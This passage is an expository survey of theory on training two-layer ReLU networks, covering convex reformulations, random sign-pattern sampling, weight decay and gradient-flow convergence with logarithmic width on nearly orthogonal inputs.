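The paper's experiments used Gaussian inputs and 100 random starts for each combination of n, d and m. When d was fixed, the width needed for rank n grew linearly with n, and more slowly for larger d. When d grew in proportion to n, the required width appeared constant, though logarithmic growth of about one neuron per doubling of n would be hard to see in these plots.

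### A cell with no minimum at all

If the Jacobian has rank n, any stationary point in the cell with nonzero output weights fits the data, but the cell may not contain a stationary point. In the earlier data, (1, 0) has label 1 and (0, 1) has label −1. Suppose two neurons are active on both inputs and have positive output weights. The Jacobian has rank 2, so the cell has no bad minimum in its interior. It has no global minimum either, because both predictions are positive throughout the cell.

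If both neurons start at w = (1, 0.1) and v = ½, the predictions are 1 and 0.1. Gradient flow reduces the second prediction to zero and ends on the boundary of the cell, at a bad local minimum with loss ½.

At moderate widths, many more random starts are in a cell with a Jacobian of rank n than in a cell that contains a global minimum. With 20 neurons and 1,000 perpendicular inputs, half with positive labels and half with negative ones, the shares are about 99.9% and 19%. The rank condition requires each example to activate some neuron, while a global minimum requires each example to activate a neuron with the right output sign.

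Karhadkar and colleagues describe the gap geometrically. The predictions available in a cell form a cone, and the cell contains a perfect fit only if the list of labels lies in that cone. Their theorem about global minima closes the gap for one-dimensional inputs, but it requires slightly more neurons with each output sign than the rank condition requires in total.

The proof of that theorem fits the labels from left to right. For each example, the cell needs a neuron of each output sign that switches on just before the example and stays on to the right. Together, the two neurons change the slope of the network's output by the required amount without changing the predictions further left. Neither neuron may switch off, so the proof gives the one with the required sign twice the slope of the other.

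For inputs in two and five dimensions, the paper has only experiments. The researchers sampled 100 cells per setting and searched each for a perfect fit to the labels. The labels were either random or generated by a quadratic polynomial or a teacher network. At the larger widths, most cells contained a perfect fit.

### Training as one convex problem

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) avoids choosing a cell by including every sign pattern at once. It considers squared loss with weight decay, which adds (β/2)(‖wᵢ‖² + vᵢ²) to the loss for each neuron. For a given product zᵢ = vᵢwᵢ, this penalty is smallest when |vᵢ| = ‖wᵢ‖, and then equals β‖zᵢ‖.

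If two neurons have the same activity pattern and output sign, we can replace them with one neuron whose product is the sum of theirs. The predictions stay the same, and the penalty doesn't rise, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. So the network needs at most one neuron for each combination of pattern and output sign.

This leads to a single problem in which every possible pattern of one neuron gets two vectors, one per output sign, and each vector must be consistent with its pattern. The objective is the loss plus β times the total length of the vectors. The problem is convex, as it is within a single cell, but its solution is a global minimum over all cells. Some solution uses at most n + 1 nonzero vectors, so the problem is equivalent to training any network with at least that many neurons.

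For 300 examples in ten dimensions, a single neuron has about 10¹⁷ possible sign patterns, which is too many to use them all. Pilanci and Ergen proposed using only the patterns of randomly drawn weight vectors. Solving this smaller problem amounts to finding the best point in the starting cell of a random network whose neurons come in pairs with opposite output signs. Munteanu and colleagues later used this initialisation. In an experiment of this size, Kim and Pilanci found that about 30 random patterns were enough for a good solution.

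### What a random sample can fit

Kim and Pilanci explained why so few patterns can work. They first let the vectors violate their patterns, so that each pattern is a fixed switch that decides which examples its vector affects. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

2κ ln(n/δ)

random patterns can then fit any labels. For inputs of length 1, κ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products xₜ·xₛ, divided by λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ from the kernel-regime proofs, so it is finite whenever no two inputs are parallel. For inputs of other lengths, dot products replace the cosines in H∞.

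The next step makes the vectors match their patterns again. If a pattern came from the random weight vector g and the solution assigns it the vector z, the neuron with the positive output weight gets z + cg and its partner gets cg. When c is large enough, both neurons have the same pattern as g, and the difference between their outputs is exactly what z contributed.

With a paired start, a Jacobian of rank n guarantees that the starting cell contains a perfect fit for any labels and in any dimension. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs, where κ = 2, the general formula gives 47 pairs for a 99% chance of such a fit, although 17 are enough.

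For other inputs of length 1, κ is at most n/λ0, so on the order of (n/λ0) log n pairs are enough. This result covers far more data than the four theorems of 2016, and the width is smaller than the n²/λ0² that Munteanu and colleagues need to prove that gradient descent converges.

For Gaussian inputs, Kim and Pilanci set n = cd for a constant c ≥ 1 and show that κ is at most 20(√c + 1)² when d is large enough. With 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, the formula gives about 2,700 pairs for a 99% chance, if d = 500 is large enough. For fixed c, the number of pairs grows only logarithmically with n.

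### The price of weight decay

With weight decay, splitting z into two vectors increases the penalty, because both may have to be much longer than z. In two dimensions, the patterns are wedges. If z has length 1 and is perpendicular to the middle line of the wedge, the total length of the two vectors is at least 2.6 for a 45-degree wedge and about 115 for a one-degree wedge. For Gaussian data, Kim and Pilanci prove that the total length is at most of order √(log n) times the length of z.

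Their main theorem states that a random sample gets within a factor C√(log 2n) of the lowest possible loss, including the penalty, for some constant C. The sample contains half as many patterns as there are neurons, and the width must be at least the larger of

m* and 320(√c + 1)² ln(n/δ),

where m* is the number of neurons in an optimal solution. Standard solvers then take time of order d³m³, so the whole method runs in polynomial time.

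The constants are large. For 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the logarithmic term is about 21,000 neurons. At this ratio of examples to dimensions, the term exceeds one neuron per example until there are about 28,000 examples. In the same 1,000-example case, the paper's factors for the separate steps of the proof multiply to at least 24,000, so the guarantee is informative only when the best possible loss is tiny, as it is with very weak weight decay.

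Stronger weight decay can also make the best solution useless. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, studied networks whose output is divided by a number α that grows with the width. The weight products must be α times as large to produce the same prediction, so the effective penalty is αβ. If αβ grows without limit, the only global minimum of a wide enough network has all its weights at zero. In the mean-field scaling, where α = m, this happens for any fixed β once the network is wide enough.

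The optimiser affects whether training reaches that minimum. In Eshima and Yamada's experiments with β above 1/α, stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero, but Adam and AdamW didn't. They give no theoretical explanation for the difference.

### What gradient methods reach

Kim and Pilanci also apply their result to ordinary training with weight decay. Earlier work had shown that a stationary point of the network corresponds to a global minimum of a convex problem that includes only some of the sign patterns. If most of those patterns are still the random ones from initialisation, the stationary point is as good as the solution from a random sample of patterns. For Gaussian data and wide enough networks, any gradient method that converges then reaches a loss within a factor of order √(log n) of the lowest possible.

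This conclusion assumes that fewer than half of the initial patterns change before training converges, and that the ones that change are a random selection. Kim and Pilanci checked how many patterns change under gradient descent, on random data and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and report that the assumption held. They also cite Li and Liang's earlier result on wide networks.

However, a neuron's sign pattern covers all n examples, so a single flipped sign changes the pattern. In Razborov's widest networks, an average of 76 signs flipped per neuron, so probably few neurons kept their whole pattern. Those runs used no weight decay and had ten examples per dimension.

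The changes depend on the data and the labels, so they are also not random. For example, when training starts with weights close to zero, early alignment can remove the patterns needed to fit the data.

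## 2025: gradient flow succeeds with logarithmic width when examples are nearly orthogonal

Early alignment does much less damage when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. Dana and colleagues proved in 2025 that gradient flow then very probably fits any nonzero labels with a width of only order log n. Their proof starts from the same event as the 2016 bound for linearly independent inputs, which is that every example is covered by a neuron that is active on it and has the right output sign. This happens with probability at least 1 − n(3/4)ᵐ. The 2016 result used this event only to show that the starting basin contains a global minimum. The 2025 proof also shows that training preserves enough of this coverage to reach such a minimum.

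### The theorem

The network's output is an average over its neurons, as in the mean-field limit, and the loss is half the average squared error. Gradient flow trains both layers. The loss converges to zero with probability at least 1 − ε under three conditions:

- The width m is at least 4 ln(n/ε).
- Every output weight starts at least as large as the norm of its neuron's weight vector, so |vᵢ| ≥ ‖wᵢ‖.
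- The correlation Γ between the inputs is less than (smallest ‖x‖²/√n) × (smallest |y|/largest |y|).

Γ depends on the n × n matrix of dot products between all pairs of inputs, with the diagonal replaced by zeros. It is the largest factor by which this matrix stretches a vector, and it is zero when the inputs are perpendicular.

For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 47 neurons, while the union bound gave 41 for a good starting basin. The numbers differ only because the theorem's constant is 1/ln(4/3), about 3.48, rounded up to 4.

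The condition on Γ is much harder to meet with many examples than with two. Two inputs of length 1 with labels 1 and −1 meet it at any angle between 45 and 135 degrees. If the second label is −0.1, the angle must be within about four degrees of 90. For random inputs of length 1, Γ is close to 2√(n/d) + n/d, so d must be of order n². With labels of equal size, 100 examples need about 42,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples need about four million. If some labels are twice as large as others, the required dimensions roughly quadruple.

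### A lower bound on the rate along the path

Let μ(t) be the rate at which the loss falls at time t, divided by the loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires μ(t) to stay above a positive constant. Dana and colleagues need this only at points on the training trajectory. It fails at some other points, such as those where one example has a nonzero error but activates no neuron, and every other example is fitted.

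They prove that

μ(t) ≥ (2/n) × (smallest ‖x‖² − Γ) × A(t).

A(t) is the smallest value, over all examples, of the sum of vᵢ² over the neurons active on that example, divided by m. The error on each example pushes the weight vectors of the neurons active on it. Pushes from different examples cannot cancel if the inputs are perpendicular, and can cancel only slightly if the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

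The loss therefore keeps falling as long as every example has an active neuron whose output weight is not close to zero. Because v² − ‖w‖² stays constant, an output weight that starts strictly larger than the norm of its weight vector can never change sign or approach zero. (The theorem also allows the two to be equal, but this step of the proof does not cover that case.)

The kernel-regime proofs also bound this rate along the path, but by keeping the whole matrix H close to its initial value. Here H can change completely, as long as every example keeps at least one active neuron.

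### One active neuron survives

If only one neuron with a positive output weight is still active on an example with a positive label, that neuron stays active. Just before it became inactive, its contribution to the prediction would be almost zero. All other active neurons have negative output weights, so the prediction would be close to zero or negative, and the error would be at least about as large as the label. That error pushes the neuron's response up. Errors on other examples may push it down, but the condition on Γ ensures that their combined push is weaker, so the response rises before it reaches zero.

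The surviving neuron can be a different one at different times. At each moment, the proof uses the neuron that responds most strongly to the example among those with the right output sign.

The survival argument fails when the inputs interact too much. This happened in the earlier example, where a single neuron started in a good cell and then became inactive on the input (−1, 1). The correlation in that example is 1, and the theorem would allow only 0.18.

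Dana and colleagues state that the theorem holds for initial weights of any size, but under the stated condition this step also needs the initial loss to be at most half the largest squared label. The step requires the combined push from the other examples to be small, and that push is at most Γ times the square root of the sum of squared errors. A network that starts with predictions near zero meets the loss requirement, though its loss may slightly exceed the limit when all the labels have the same size. Very large initial weights can violate the requirement, and the step then needs inputs that are closer to perpendicular.

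### Signs that change without harm

With exactly perpendicular inputs, the error on one example has no effect on a neuron's response to another. A neuron that is inactive on an example stays inactive on it. If a neuron is active on an example but has the wrong output sign, its response shrinks. In sufficiently high dimensions, all such responses reach zero within a time of order n and stay there. A random neuron starts active with the wrong output sign on a quarter of the examples, so in a network of 47 neurons and 1,000 examples, about 11,750 of the 47,000 neuron–example pairs become inactive. This does not harm the fit, because these neurons could only make the predictions on those examples worse.

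Their responses stop at exactly zero, the boundary of the starting cell. Since no inactive neuron becomes active and no output weight changes sign, gradient flow stays in the closed starting cell. So gradient flow reaches a global minimum exactly when the starting basin contains one, provided that the inputs are perpendicular, the labels are nonzero, and each output weight starts strictly larger than the norm of its weight vector.

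When inputs are nearly orthogonal, a neuron's response to an example can cross zero and later come back, so the training path can leave the starting basin. The covering event still guarantees that this basin contains a global minimum and that training reaches a global minimum, possibly in another basin.

### Why early alignment is harmless here

In the three-example case that traps networks of any width, the useful neurons became active on more examples as they turned, until they all pointed the same way. Γ is about 1.5 for those inputs, but the theorem requires it to be at most 0.06.

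This sequence does not occur when the inputs are perpendicular. A neuron then turns towards the examples it is active on without becoming active on any others, so neurons that start active on different sets of examples end up pointing in different directions. If the inputs are only nearly perpendicular, a neuron can gain or lose some examples as it turns, but the survival argument still applies to each example separately. That argument does not depend on how small the initial weights are.

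### Is logarithmic width necessary?

If the inputs are perpendicular, an example that no neuron covers at the start can never be fitted, because inactive neurons stay inactive and output signs are fixed. The chance of success is therefore at most the chance that every example activates some neuron, which is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ. For this to reach 1 − ε, the width must be at least about

log₂(n/ε) ≈ 1.44 ln(n/ε).

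Dana and colleagues state a larger lower bound, 3 ln(n/ε) − 2, but their derivation has an error. It replaces (ε/n)^(3 ln 2) with ε/n as if the first were at least as large as the second. The first is smaller, because ε/n is below 1 and the exponent 3 ln 2 is about 2.08. The step works only if the constant 3 is lowered to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, which still makes logarithmic growth necessary.

Taking the output signs into account gives a better constant. Suppose half the labels are positive and half negative. One of the two output signs belongs to at most m/2 neurons, and these must cover n/2 examples. The chance of success is at most (1 − 2^(−m/2))^(n/2), so the width must be at least about 2.89 ln(n/(2ε)). For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the first argument gives a lower bound of 17 neurons and this one gives 32, while the exact requirement is 40. The printed formula gives 33, which is a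 valid lower bound here, although the proof does not establish it.

### When output weights start too small

The condition |vᵢ| ≥ ‖wᵢ‖ stops output weights from changing sign. Dana and colleagues say the condition may not be necessary, but they prove training can fail without it, even with two perpendicular inputs and two neurons that cover both examples.

For instance, let the input (1, 0) have label 10 and the input (0, 1) have label −5. Both neurons start with weights (1, 1), and their output weights are 0.01 and −0.01. Each example has a neuron whose output weight has the same sign as its label, so the starting basin contains a perfect fit. But the larger label dominates at first and raises both output weights, so the negative one soon becomes positive. With both output weights positive, the network can't produce the label −5. The error on that example drives both neurons' responses to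 it down to zero, and its prediction stays there. The network fits the first example, but the average squared error stops at 12.5.

PyTorch's default settings do not initialise networks as the theorem requires. In high dimensions, they give each first-layer weight vector a norm of about 0.58. Output weights are at most 1/√m, or 0.16 for 39 neurons, so no neuron is likely to meet the condition. For their experiments, Dana and colleagues drew the weight vectors first and then chose output weights larger than the vectors' norms.

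### How fast the loss falls

The theorem guarantees that the loss eventually falls exponentially, at a rate of at least order 1/n. The factor 1/n comes from averaging the loss over the examples. With the same averaging, the rate in the kernel regime for orthonormal inputs is also of order 1/n.

For perpendicular inputs, Dana and colleagues also show that the final rate is at most of order 1/√n for a fixed width. Where it falls between order 1/n and order 1/√n depends on how many examples each neuron has to fit. Suppose the neurons divide the data into groups of k examples, with each neuron active only on its own group. A neuron's weights must grow to fit k labels at once, and larger weights make the predictions change faster. The rate is then of order √k/n. With 10,000 examples, it is of order 1/100 if one neuron fits them all and 1/10,000 if each neuron fits one.

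Dana and colleagues conjecture that the final rate is of order 1/√n for most random starts. They trained 500 networks on between 1,000 and 2,000 perpendicular inputs in 2,000 dimensions, and the measured rates fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Because n only doubles over this range, a logarithmic factor is hard to rule out.

### Thousands of examples in 100 dimensions

To see how many examples these networks can fit in practice, Dana and colleagues trained another 500 networks on random inputs in 100 dimensions. They used from 2,500 to 3,500 examples, with 25 runs for each number of examples. The labels were random numbers between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The networks had 38 or 39 neurons, the width at which the union bound gives a 95% chance of a good start.

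Training almost always succeeded with up to about 2,900 examples and almost always failed with more than about 3,100. In further experiments with 30 neurons and between 10 and 100 dimensions, this threshold grew in proportion to the dimension d. It also grew with the width, but less than proportionally.

The theorem covers only √d random examples, up to a constant, which is at most a handful in 100 dimensions. The networks in the experiment fitted nearly 30 times as many examples as dimensions. This is close to the limit set by their size, since 39 neurons have only 3,900 first-layer weights. Similarly, in Razborov's earlier experiments, 100 neurons fitted 5,000 examples in the same dimension.

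Two details of the experiment affect how we should read the threshold. Dana and colleagues counted a run as successful once its loss fell below about 1/(2n), roughly 0.01% of its initial value. Every prediction then has the right sign, which they took to guarantee that the loss would go to zero. But their proof of this requires Γ to be smaller than the smallest ‖x‖², which is impossible when n is greater than d. They also counted a run as a failure if it did not reach the target within a fixed time, about 1,500 steps for 3,000 examples, so some failures may just have been slow runs.

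The failures beyond the threshold were small, with the final loss at about 0.6% of its initial value. This corresponds to missing about 18 of the 3,000 examples, or to smaller errors spread over more of them. The paper equates it with fitting all but one example, but that would leave only about 0.03% of the initial loss.

### Why the proof stops at √d

The survival argument allows for the worst case, in which the errors on all other examples push a neuron in the same harmful direction. Suppose there are 1,000 random inputs of length 1 in 100,000 dimensions, with labels of 1 or −1. If one example's error pushes a neuron's response to that example with strength 1, the proof guarantees only that the opposing push from the others is at most 6.6. But a neuron is active on about 500 of the other examples, and if their errors had random signs, their total push would typically be about 0.07.

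This suggests that a network could fit a number of examples roughly proportional to d, perhaps with a logarithmic factor. A proof would have to show that training does not align the errors with the inputs in a harmful way. A proof for n > d, which the experiments reach, would also need a different lower bound on the rate, because the factor (smallest ‖x‖² − Γ) is then zero or negative.

The method does cover one special set of 2d examples, made up of d perpendicular inputs and their opposites. An input and its opposite never activate the same neuron, so they do not interfere. The argument fails if the two are only almost opposite, because both can then activate a few of the same neurons.

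### Neurons that switch on one at a time

The theorem shows that the network fits the data, but not which of the many perfect fits it finds. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) determined this for perpendicular inputs and initial weights that shrink towards zero, with |vᵢ| = ‖wᵢ‖. Their proof needs the same logarithmic width and covers this case of equality, which the earlier proof left out.

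In this limit, the loss stays on a plateau until one neuron suddenly grows and fits all the remaining examples it covers. The loss then stays on a lower plateau until the next neuron grows. A neuron's growth rate depends on the labels of the remaining examples it covers, so a short algorithm can predict the order and timing of the neurons' growth without training the network.

For example, suppose four orthonormal inputs all have label 1. Neuron A covers the first three, and neuron B covers the last two. Both start with a tiny size α and grow exponentially, A at rate √3/4 and B at rate √2/4. A reaches full size first, at time 2.31 ln(1/α), and fits its three examples. B has one unfitted example left, so its rate drops to 1/4, and it reaches full size at time 3.04 ln(1/α).

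With many examples, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, so around log n neurons fit nearly all of them. The last neurons to switch on may fit only one or two examples each, and the final rate for those examples would then be of order 1/n. The conjectured rate of 1/√n therefore probably does not hold for vanishingly small initial weights.

The trained network is also reasonably simple, as measured by the sum of its squared weights. In the example with four inputs, half this sum is √3 + 1, about 2.73, while the minimum for a perfect fit is 2. Town and colleagues prove that for very large n and labels of 1 and −1, the sum is very probably at most five times the minimum.

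Reaching the minimum itself takes far more neurons. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion had proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that training from small weights reaches it on orthogonal inputs, but they assumed that one neuron covers all the positive examples and another covers all the negative ones. If all the labels are positive, a random neuron covers all n examples with probability 2^(−(n+1)). For 20 examples, this is about one in two million. By contrast, 27 neurons are enough for a 99% chance that at least one neuron covers each example.

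This difference matters with weight decay, because a global minimum must then have small weights as well as fit the data. In their 2025 paper on weight decay, Boursier and colleagues proved that a width of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) log n is enough for almost every cell to contain a global minimum and no bad local one. They used orthogonal inputs to show that widths this large can be necessary.

### Towards d proportional to n

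Dana and colleagues said the next step they were most enthusiastic about was a proof for d proportional to n. Later papers have made progress on related questions, but this problem still appears to be open. Town and colleagues assume exactly perpendicular inputs and leave nearly perpendicular ones for future work.

Lai and colleagues study gradient descent with small finite steps, rather than gradient flow, on networks with one or two neurons. Unlike the survival argument, their analysis tracks the examples on which a neuron is inactive as well as those on which it is active. For random inputs with equal variance in every direction, the weights end up at a distance of order √(n/d) from the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Their theorems still require d to be at least of order n².

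Tinaz and colleagues do allow many more examples than dimensions. They prove that gradient descent on both layers, started from small random weights, succeeds when n is at least a constant times d, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d. But their network has only two neurons and their labels are a linear function of the input, so the result does not apply to the random labels that the networks of 38 or 39 neurons fitted.
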